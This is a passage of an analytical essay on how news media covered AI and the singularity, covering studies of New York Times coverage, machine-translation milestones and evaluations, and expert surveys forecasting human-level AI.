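The researchers also looked for keywords that the newspaper attached to AI articles more often than chance would predict. In their example, 25 of the 80 articles with the keyword "space" are about AI. If one article in a thousand were about AI, fewer than one of the 80 would be expected to be about AI by chance. For 2010–2015, their sample of characteristic keywords includes "doomsday", "driverless vehicles", "computer vision", "empathy" and "start-ups". This does not establish that the newspaper linked machine learning with the end of the world, because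 a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify for the sample, and "doomsday" and "computer vision" may not have appeared on the same articles.

### How solid the loss-of-control figure is

To choose a voting rule, Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one worker had marked with one particular concern, military uses of AI.

| Votes required | Labelled paragraphs that really voiced the concern | Real cases found |
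|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The figure in the first row had to be 100%, because they did not look for cases that all three workers had missed. They chose the one-vote rule because many concerns were rare and a stricter rule would have lost too many cases. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years.

If each worker had wrongly ticked the box for one paragraph in a hundred, mistakes alone would have produced almost 240 labels, more than the 231 actually recorded. The workers must have made fewer mistakes than that, but a fair number of the labels may still be errors.

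If errors of this kind were equally common in all years, they would not create a rising trend, but they would make a real increase look proportionally smaller. If the true share rose from 1% to 5% and errors added one percentage point throughout, the measured share would rise from 2% to 6%, so a fivefold increase would look threefold. A change in article length is a bigger problem. If each paragraph has a 2% chance of getting the label, an article with one paragraph on AI has a 2% chance of counting, and an article with six has an 11% chance. The method does not correct for this, so if the newspaper's later articles discussed AI at greater length, that could explain part of the increase.

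The figures for single years are also unreliable because mentions averaged fewer than eight a year, and probably far fewer in the 1980s. If the true average is two a year and the mentions are independent, about one year in seven will have none and about one in seven will have four or more. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a rise that lasts several years.

Even when the labels are correct, the count measures how often the newspaper raised the subject, including to report doubts, and not how often its writers shared the fear. For example, Fast and Horvitz illustrate the trend with a passage from Markoff's 2009 story about the largely sceptical AAAI panel, in which scientists debate limits on research that might lead to "loss of human control".

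To see whether the trend was limited to the New York Times, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a sample they checked, about four in five of its flags were correct. The share of posts about loss of control followed much the same path as in the newspaper, which is decent evidence that the rise was not just a habit of one group of editors. It doesn't show who influenced whom, since Reddit users read and share news stories.

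### What happened to the singularity

The workers had two categories for the singularity, one for benefits to humanity, such as immortality, and one for harm, such as machines replacing or killing people. Fast and Horvitz discuss no trend for either, although they describe trends for most of their other categories. They warn that some of their data are sparse. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper mentioned the singularity too rarely to show a clear pattern, but their text does not confirm this.

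Some neighbouring categories come close to the older ideas. One covers loss of control, which Good already worried about, with Skynet as an example. Another covers people merging with AI in a good way, a hope that became more common. This category resembles Kurzweil's prediction, but the researchers defined it to include robotic limbs for disabled people, so a story about a better artificial hand would count. No category covers Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee the future beyond a certain point.

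The study probably understates how often readers saw the link. It left out paragraphs about deep learning or the singularity that contained none of its three search terms, and the researchers do not list "A.I.", the abbreviation the newspaper usually prints. More importantly, the New York Times was one of the more careful outlets, and most of the people who brought up the singularity were headline writers, bloggers and readers elsewhere.

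The measure of optimism doesn't show how often the newspaper wrote about a singularity either, because those stories can be optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Some people look forward to merging with machines in 2045, while others expect the same machines to wipe us out. If the newspaper had printed equal numbers of both kinds of story, the ratio of optimistic to pessimistic coverage could have stayed the same however many it printed.

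Garvey and Maskal's sentiment analysis did not support the common complaint that the news media are biased against AI, according to Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that a news database lists with AI as a main subject. They found hardly any between 2010 and 2015, then a steady increase from about 2016 to a peak in 2019.

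The two teams counted different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the steep rise from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz included any article with a relevant paragraph, even if the rest was about cars or films. Much of the early rise may therefore have come from articles that mentioned AI only briefly. In that case, few stories were devoted to the subject, which would help explain why people remembered a prominent one such as Time's "2045" cover.

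### What the public thought

Fast and Horvitz take their trends as a sign that more people believed dangerous AI might soon be possible. Newspaper paragraphs are only indirect evidence of that. Opinion polls would be better, and Fast and Horvitz cite two. In the first, from 2015, the British Science Association reported that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. The second is a 2016 poll by the American television programme 60 Minutes. Fast and Horvitz do not give the sample sizes or the wording of the questions, and without the wording it is hard to know whether the one in three thought disaster was likely or only possible.

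They also write that such polls show "increasing existential fear", though they note that nobody had repeated the polls over time. A single poll can show that a fear is common but not that it is growing.

Later polls show how much people's answers depend on the question. In a Gallup survey of Americans in 2018, 76% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. This is compatible with the British result, even apart from the different countries and years, because a person can expect AI to improve their own life and still worry about the fate of humanity. In 2019 Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and included the answer that AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens, which more people chose than any other. None of these questions was about the singularity.

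*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises research from 2023 suggesting that most Americans worried more about jobs than about human extinction. Fast, writing on HackerNoon, was concerned that experts had become more sceptical about radical progress in the near term while the public had become more afraid of it. Russell had reported the opposite about senior researchers in 2014, so Fast's claim about experts was at least disputed.

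### Films, myths and religion

Films are the most obvious explanation for the way journalists wrote about AI. Editors illustrated Price's warning with the Terminator, and reporters compared Google's cat network to Skynet, knowing that readers would probably understand the references. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited by Kelley and colleagues, only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* argues that most people's idea of AI comes more from decades of fiction than from real technology.

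There is therefore good evidence that films supplied the images, but much weaker evidence that they caused writers to see the singularity in machine-learning results. According to Fast and Horvitz, the keyword "science fiction" was most closely tied to AI in the New York Times in the early 1990s, when AI coverage was falling toward its lowest point.

An older tradition of writing about computers may also have contributed. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore searched Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to the mid-1970s and closely read about 100 articles from each. They describe a habit of applying words from human life to machines. In 1971, for example, New Scientist headlined a report on a robot with a sense of touch "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". Writers also assumed that computers would later succeed at what they currently failed to do. In 1964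 a contributor had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities.

Both habits were still common in the 2010s. Google compared its network to a newborn brain, and Kurzweil expected slow early progress to turn into an explosion. Natale and Ballatore also pointed out that researchers wrote many of the exaggerated articles in the two magazines. This corrected an earlier account by the computer science professor C. Dianne Martin, who had blamed journalists for the exaggerations and credited computer scientists with trying to stop them. Jordan reached a conclusion similar to Natale and Ballatore's about his own time.

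Natale and Ballatore also claim that critics helped to keep the idea of a thinking machine alive. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Such objections gave writers in the magazines something to argue about. In a later handbook chapter, Ballatore and Natale extend the claim to the present and call controversy a "functional element" of the myth.

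This interpretation fits the exchange between Allen and Kurzweil, which gave editors two articles on the singularity instead of one. But it is hard to test, because both praise and criticism count in its favour. A better test would compare subjects that attracted critics with similar subjects that did not, and measure which stayed in the news longer. The magazines are also not enough to establish whether a journalist in 2012 was following a pattern from 1964 or arrived at the same comparisons independently.

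Natale and Ballatore use "myth" to mean a story, true or false, that gives people a shared sense of where a technology is going. They insist on explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. Even if they are completely right about why people talk about thinking machines, whether anyone will build one remains an open question.

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued that the promise of thinking machines recast religious hopes in technical language. He called this "Apocalyptic AI", and *Imagining the thinking machine* lists purity, perfection and immortality among the hopes he meant. Time's cover, with its promise that "man becomes immortal", is a clear example. Horvitz and Lanier had also compared the idea to religion.

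The resemblance is real, but it does not show that religious habits of thought produced the stories. Kurzweil's stated reasons were mostly about the cost of computing, and Good's argument about machines designing machines contains no promise of salvation. One could reply that Good's explosion is the apocalypse without the heaven, but then the religious explanation would fit every possible story about very powerful machines, and no story could count against it. Comparing the press in countries with different religious traditions would be more informative, because it could show whether the link was weaker where people don't expect an end of days.

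Films, myths and religions all existed well before 2009, so they can't explain why coverage grew when it did.

### Companies, famous names and readers

One possible reason is the influence of technology companies, which had a growing number of AI products to announce. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), researchers who examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

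An article's sources do seem to affect its tone. Vicsek and colleagues analysed 208 articles about AI from mid-2021 to mid-2022 and recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted no one with a stake. Some of this difference must come from the choice of subject, since an article about a product launch will naturally quote the company and describe what the product is good for. The study is still the best statistical evidence for any of these explanations, although its articles appeared well after the singularity stories.

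Coverage could favour AI without mentioning the singularity. Vicsek and colleagues found that terms such as "superintelligence" were almost absent from their articles, and that writers who used them tended to do so critically. For *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), Hernandes and Corsi used a computer to sort 3,560 articles by topic. Uses of AI at work and new products dominated, and the singularity was not among the topics. At the demonstrations of 2011 to 2014, people from IBM, Google and Microsoft also promised useful products and left the singularity to others. If reporters had relied entirely on company sources, there might have been fewer singularity stories.

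Companies may have contributed less directly. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue that British news outlets, through their choice of sources and comparisons, created the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem able to solve almost any problem. Someone who followed the news in 2011 and 2012 would have read that AI had won a quiz show, recognised cats and translated a lecture, and could easily have pictured one machine that did all three, even if no single article claimed that a machine was generally intelligent. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly argues that calling so many separate systems "artificial intelligence" creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly.

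This seems to me the most plausible account of how reports about narrow programs could suggest something general, but

 the evidence for it comes from close reading of the articles, not from their readers. An experiment could test it by showing people the same stories with the programs described either as "AI" or as separate pieces of software, and asking what they expect next. The shared name was also less misleading for deep learning than for AI in general. Watson had little in common with the cat network, but the networks that recognised speech, traffic signs and promising drug molecules all used versions of one method.

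Famous people also began to warn about AI. Neri and Cozman, cited by Brauner and colleagues, argued that public awareness of existential risk from AI may come more from what experts say than from anything that has gone wrong. The warnings of 2014 fit this argument well. No AI system had come close to escaping human control, yet Hawking's few sentences to the BBC led to headlines about the end of mankind. One passage that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate growing concern about ethics names both Musk and Hawking. Their statements can explain part of the alarm after May 2014, but not the rise in coverage that had begun more than four years earlier.

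Writers also had a commercial reason to choose these subjects. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (Approximately Correct) that educated people who heard what he did for a living asked him about the singularity "with startling regularity". He blamed futurists and the press. One reader replied that journalists consistently distinguished narrow AI from general AI, and Lipton answered that most of the coverage was "rubbish", but neither had counted articles.

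Lipton reported that when he blogged for a data-science website, articles about deep learning attracted roughly ten times as many readers as other stories. This is one person's experience on one site. It gives editors a good reason to print more stories about neural networks, but it doesn't show that putting the singularity in the headline brought in more readers.

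## Whether better translation was a sign of general intelligence

Machine translation is a good way to check whether the news stories were right about the technology, which counting them cannot show. People had linked translation to human-level AI long before it worked well, and researchers have measured its quality every year since.

One side held that good translation requires understanding, so progress in translation is progress towards human-level AI. Good and Kurzweil had both linked translation with intelligence. Hofstadter, who also translates, described his own process in a passage reprinted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*. He lets the ideas of the original "slosh back and forth" in his mind until they call up related ideas, and only then looks for words in the other language.

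The other side thought patterns in text might be enough. In 1947 the mathematician Warren Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself it was "really written in English", as if translating were decoding. (Hofstadter quotes the letter disapprovingly in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*.) Lanier had made a similar point about the programs of his day.

This question mixes up translation quality with understanding. People can test whether a program can translate as well as a professional from text alone. It is much harder to test whether such a program understands what it translates, and a high score isn't enough to tell.

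### One network for the whole sentence

Neural machine translation, which research groups developed from about 2014, does without the phrase probabilities of statistical systems such as the one in the Tianjin demonstration. An encoder network turns each piece of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. A decoder network then writes the translation one word at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next word a probability:

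P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

Training adjusts the weights of both networks together, so as to raise this probability for translations that people have written.

The decoder also needs a mechanism, called attention, to find the relevant part of the source. Attention gives each source word a score s, then calculates the word's share by dividing its eˢ by the sum of eˢ for all the source words. Suppose the decoder is choosing a Chinese word for "bank" in "The bank where he used to fish was covered in snow". If "bank" scores 3, "fish" 2 and "snow" 1 (invented numbers), and the other words score too low to matter, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The decoder works from a mixture of the encoder's lists in those proportions. "Fish" can therefore push the choice towards *hé'àn* (riverbank) even though it comes five words after "bank", where a statistical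 system could easily miss it.

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Takes on Translation* that Google's system did no better than the academic neural ones for the first time at the 2015 Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. Google began to switch to neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) explained that earlier neural systems had been slow, bad at rare words and prone to leaving out part of a sentence. Google sped its system up with special chips and penalised translations that skipped source words. To handle rare words, it split words into pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud", a method borrowed from its speech recogniser.

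Google announced that the new system reduced translation errors by about 60%, and Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool* repeated the figure. The figure came from ratings rather than a count of errors. People fluent in both languages scored 500 sentences for each language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the percentage is how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. The last column below instead gives the reduction in the distance from a perfect 6.

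| Translation | Old system | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Distance from 6 reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

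The gain is large by either measure, and a perfect 6 is a harsh standard when human translators averaged about 5. Wu and colleagues warned that the sentences were fairly simple, and that raters saw them in isolation and did not always fully understand them.

Researchers immediately disagreed about what the network had learned. Quoc Le of Google, who had worked on the cat network, told Scientific American that the word pieces somehow "combine to represent meaning". Google also reported "reasonable" translations between two languages that it had never paired in training, and asked whether the network had found a common code for sentences with the same meaning. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University suspected that the code covered only words and short phrases, and called it "kind of a shallow mapping", according to Communications of the ACM. The result fits both views, because translating between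 unpaired languages requires something shared, but a shared stock of phrases might be enough.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the kind of network Google used, thought machines would truly match people only after they had watched videos of cats falling from trees and controlled robots that feel pain.

### Human parity, one sentence at a time

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

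A system can meet a definition of this kind more easily if the test is insensitive. If raters prefer the human translation in 60% of comparisons, 20 comparisons will typically split 12 to 8, which could easily be chance, while 200 will typically split 120 to 80, which could not easily be chance. Microsoft's test was large, however, with at least 1,827 ratings for each system. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one translation, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately it gave the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0. Human quality evidently varied, since translators Microsoft hired through an agency averaged 68.5 and the competition's own human translation averaged 62.1.

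The winning entry combined nine networks and was not a product. Microsoft's public translator scored 56.0 and Google's 54.1. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. According to Microsoft, Arul Menezes, who had led the translation team for Skype Translator, described the result as a best case in terms of data. Tie-Yan Liu, another member of the team, said nobody knew whether machines would ever translate any text as accurately and lyrically as a person.

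The system also bears on Ng's argument that translation programs had already been trained on practically all the translated text in existence. The team also trained it on untranslated text. One program translated English sentences into Chinese, and the team used the resulting pairs as extra training material for translating Chinese into English. This raised the basic system's BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, from 24.2 to 25.6. Running out of human translations was therefore less of a barrier than it had seemed in 2015.

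Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the test had hidden the machine's mistakes by showing one sentence at a time. They gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience, and asked which was better. Four judged meaning against the Chinese original, and four judged only the English. The table leaves out ties.

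| What raters compared | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English style, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English style, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's result, since the difference could be due to chance. In the other rows, the human translation did significantly better. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", any of which might pass if its sentence were read alone.

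This was a small study, and its raters often disagreed. Their agreement was between 0.13 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But the result is easy to believe, because the machine translated each sentence separately and had no way to keep a name consistent. Some of the Chinese text in Microsoft's test had also been translated from English, so the machine was partly turning translations back into their original language. Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese. Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the same problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) and complained of "hyperbolic claims" from large developers, including one company's claim to have "cracked" Russian.

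Leaving out context was a design flaw in both the system and the test. Läubli and colleagues expected that later systems might narrow the gap by processing whole documents. Their 2018 study refuted the claim of parity but did not show that parity needed a new kind of machine.

### His car and her car

Hofstadter's essay on Google Translate appeared in The Atlantic in January 2018. In the opening, reprinted in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he describes discovering that a friend who spoke Danish and a Danish woman who spoke fluent English habitually e-mailed each other through the program. He wanted to know how good it was.

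Hofstadter began with a short remark about a couple who have two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes his explanation of why this is hard to translate. In French, the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars are *sa voiture* and a literal translation loses the distinction. A French translator has to notice this and add words such as *à lui* (his) and *à elle* (hers). Google Translate did badly, and he concluded that it was processing words without any idea of what they were about.

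Hofstadter also tried Google Translate on a passage from a memoir by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang. In *South Study Walking* (2018), he described the memoir's prose as educated and lively but not especially arcane, and set the machine's version beside his own. A Language Log writer translated the passage independently before reading either version, and defended the program in the post *Don't blame Google Translate*. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators, but said Hofstadter went "badly wrong" in parts of his argument about AI.

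His examples show which mistakes the program made but not how common they were, because he chose the examples himself. He was also testing Google's free public service, which was not a good guide to what the technology could do. Three months earlier, it had scored 15 points lower than Microsoft's research system in the parity test.

The annual competition gives a better idea of where translation stands now. Its organisers titled their 2023 report *LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet* and their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, both listed in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026). LLMs are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, and MT is machine translation. The 2025 report is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

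*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test than Microsoft's. Systems received whole documents, including opinion pieces, social-media threads and speech, and for several kinds of text the organisers picked documents that a program had rated as difficult for machines. Professional annotators marked the errors. The human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, so at least one system did better in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was the best system in 14 pairs.

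These human translations were probably not the best that people can do, given what Microsoft had found in 2018. But the main objection from that year no longer applies, because the raters now had the context. Schmidhuber's prediction also looks wrong, because translation reached this level without robots that feel pain. *REBEAL* (2026) states in its full title that human references are no longer the best translation and that automatic measures do not detect this. The 2025 results support the worry about such measures. One system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower.

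Leading systems still have trouble with sentences like Hofstadter's. Special tests in the 2025 evaluation found problems with the choice and agreement of gender in some language pairs, as well as with specialised terms and non-standard writing. Results for 2026 are due at a conference in Budapest on 28–29 October, according to WMT (2026). The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a test of whether systems translating from Turkish, which has one word for "he" and "she", assume that people in certain jobs are men, which is close to the reverse of the French problem. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) also lists translation from English into small languages such as Ladin and Northern Sámi, for which there is little text to learn from.

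Kurzweil's forecast that machines would translate as well as people by 2029 therefore looks likely to come true, with three years left. For written text in some language pairs, it arguably already has. The forecast is less certain for conversation, since speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because the systems worked from transcripts with recognition errors. Such errors also caused trouble for the chain of programs in 2012.

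His exception for literature is more doubtful than it seemed in 2011, as literary texts turned out to be the easiest for the systems to translate. But the organisers had too few literary texts to select the difficult ones. The English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, so the result is little evidence of how well the systems would translate poetry.

Kurzweil linked his 2029 forecast for translation to human-level AI because he thought command of language was the core of intelligence. His reasons for the translation forecast did not require human-level AI to arrive by the same date. If translation arrives first, that is some evidence against the link, even though he would have forecast translation well.

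### The singularity in seconds per word

Translated (2022), a translation company in Rome, announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the singularity. It used the average time per word that professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine's draft. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds, and would reach 1 second in around five years. At that point, the company said, checking a machine's work would take no longer than checking a colleague's.

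Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes an unusually large dataset of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, who worked on real jobs in many fields. But the company chose six languages with plenty of data and good results (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), so the trend may not hold for others. The translators also switched from Google's statistical system to its neural one, and then to Translated's own, while the data were being collected.

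The company left out sentences that needed no editing, which could make progress look slower than it was. Suppose that 20 of 100 equally long sentences need no editing and take 1 second per word to check, while the other 80 take 3.5 seconds per word. Later, 60 need no editing and the other 40 take 3 seconds per word. The average time per word falls from 3 seconds to 1.8 for all sentences, but only from 3.5 to 3 for edited ones.

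Changes in the texts, the translators or the editing software could raise or lower the figure. Translated argued that the software and the quality of the finished work had too little effect to matter. A controlled study avoids this problem. For example, *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) had 18 professionals work on the same English documents in six very different languages, but it covers a single moment and so cannot show a trend.

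The predicted date depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two published figures falls by 0.2 seconds a year and reaches 1 second in about 2028. It would reach zero five years later, which is impossible because checking a translation always takes some time, so the decline must eventually slow. If the time instead falls by a constant percentage, about 7% a year, it reaches 1 second in about 2032. The company reported that its data followed a straight line remarkably closely, which favours the earlier date but doesn't guarantee it.

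Its explanation for the straight line was that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that computing power, data and better algorithms had supplied those resources. On that account, exponential growth in resources produced only steady improvement in translation, far from the runaway improvement that most people mean by a singularity.

Translated's statement moves from "singularity in artificial intelligence" to "the singularity in translation" two sentences later. The company linked the two by saying that many AI researchers regard solving translation as the closest thing to producing artificial general intelligence. In a press release, it replaced "closest thing" with the stronger "equivalent". The trade magazine MultiLingual ran the company's own headline about measuring "the Speed to Singularity in AI", above a text that defined the singularity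 as the moment when AI equals human intelligence. *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, the magazine's other report, covered only what the data measured. The Next Web quoted Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, as saying that the singularity was "really close".

Equal editing times would only show that machine drafts were as easy to check as human ones. A calculator's sum takes no longer to check than an accountant's, but that doesn't mean the calculator could do the rest of the accountant's job. Editing time measures only one product of a translator's intelligence, not whatever else the translator can do. It may not even measure that product fully, since two drafts can take equally long to correct and still contain different kinds of mistakes. By the company's own count, machine translations had about 50 errors per thousand words,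 compared with 10 after a professional had reviewed them.

### From translation to language models

A better argument for a link between translation and general intelligence, which Translated did not make, is that today's general-purpose language models use a network design built primarily for translation. Google researchers introduced this design, the Transformer, in 2017, and Hassan and colleagues based their system on it the following year.

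Earlier translation networks read a sentence word by word, which made training slow and long sentences hard to translate. A Transformer applies attention within the sentence, so it can relate each word directly to every other word. Because it doesn't have to finish one word before starting on the next, it can do many calculations at once during training, which lets engineers train much larger networks on much more text.

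Turning a translator of this kind into a language model takes a surprisingly small change. At each step, the translator estimates

P(next word | source sentence, words so far)

Without the source sentence, this becomes

P(next word | words so far)

which developers can train on any text at all, with no translations needed. OpenAI's GPT models, in which the T stands for Transformer, learned in this way. They can answer questions and write programs as well as translate.

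Work on translation produced a central part of the most general AI systems that exist, and those systems then became the best translators. People who thought that translation was a step towards general AI can reasonably count this in their favour. Ming Zhou of Microsoft said in 2018 that research on machine translation could "apply to the whole field of AI research", though he was talking about his team's training methods.

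But only the design carried over, not the ability to translate. Microsoft's 2018 system used a Transformer and could only translate Chinese news. Its high score was therefore not a sign of general intelligence in the system itself, and would have been a poor basis for predicting what the same design could do with different training. The 2012 and 2014 demonstrations were an even worse basis, because researchers soon abandoned the statistical translation method Microsoft had used in Tianjin.

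The success of general models could mean that the best translation requires understanding. These models can often explain a joke or work out who owns which car, and such abilities ought to help. But their size and training could also explain the difference, since they are larger than most dedicated translation systems and have learned from far more text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same text, one of them solely to translate, and compare how they handle sentences like Hofstadter's.

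## Whether the advances showed that self-improving machines were near

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and in 2012 no machine could. Translating well does not show that a program can design anything, so anyone who took that year's results as a sign of self-improvement was extrapolating a long way. Two philosophers at Oxford asked AI researchers how far off they thought self-improving machines were.

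### What researchers expected in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the words "singularity" and "artificial intelligence", which might have put some people off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The dates in the table are medians.

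| Group | Replies | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 |

The last row, which people usually quote, depends heavily on who replied. The general-intelligence conferences supplied 42% of the answers, and their attendees are committed to building machines with general intelligence. The other groups all gave dates eight to ten years later for an even chance of such machines. Two thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller had organised or hosted, alone or with Bostrom.

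The people who refused may also have differed from those who replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, wrote back that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether the two groups differed. They also conceded that "most human professions" was ambiguous, since a machine might be able to do most of the occupations listed in a directory but few of the jobs that most people have.

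Answers had been very different at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 100 of 123 people said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or never would. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the predicted date can depend on the question and the audience.

One of Müller and Bostrom's questions was close to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 10%, and 5% among the most-cited authors. When the period was thirty years, the medians were 75% and 50%. So even researchers who expected very capable machines mostly did not expect them to far surpass humans soon afterward.

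### The trouble with published dates

People who publish dates for human-level AI form another distinct sample. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257, the same 95 that Brooks later cited. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of any range, and he left the date unchanged if the prediction was for a slightly weaker or much stronger machine. About a third of the predictions, regardless of when they were made, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The data did not fit the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

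Armstrong and Sotala thought that experts would be bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive because they get no feedback. An AI researcher who predicts 2035 may never find out whether the date was right, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next morning whether it rained.

The finding that Brooks relied on, that experts' dates looked just like everybody else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that the researchers had apparently used showed whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

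| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though he warned that the data were very sparse. The difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. The predicted dates had passed for only 15 of the predictions by 2012, and all 15 had failed.

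Published predictions probably also over-represent bold people. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972, in which fewer than one in five expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years. Anyone who knows only the period's famous overconfident quotations would have guessed a much higher figure.

### Scoring the claims of 2011 to 2015

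Some of the period's claims were specific enough to check, at least after slight rewording. The table lists a reasonable test for each claim and its status in late 2026.

| Claim | Right if | Wrong if | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | A machine can do most intellectual work about as well as people by the end of 2029 | None can | Not yet due |
| Musk, November 2014: serious danger within five years, ten at most | General AI caused something seriously dangerous by November 2024 | It did not | Wrong, on the natural reading |
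| Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake | Growing difficulty holds off the singularity beyond 2045 | The singularity comes by 2045 | Undecided, but one of their reasons has failed |
| Ng: like overpopulation on Mars | The danger stays remote for generations, and early work on it was useless | The danger arrives within decades, or early work helped | Timing looks wrong; usefulness undecided |
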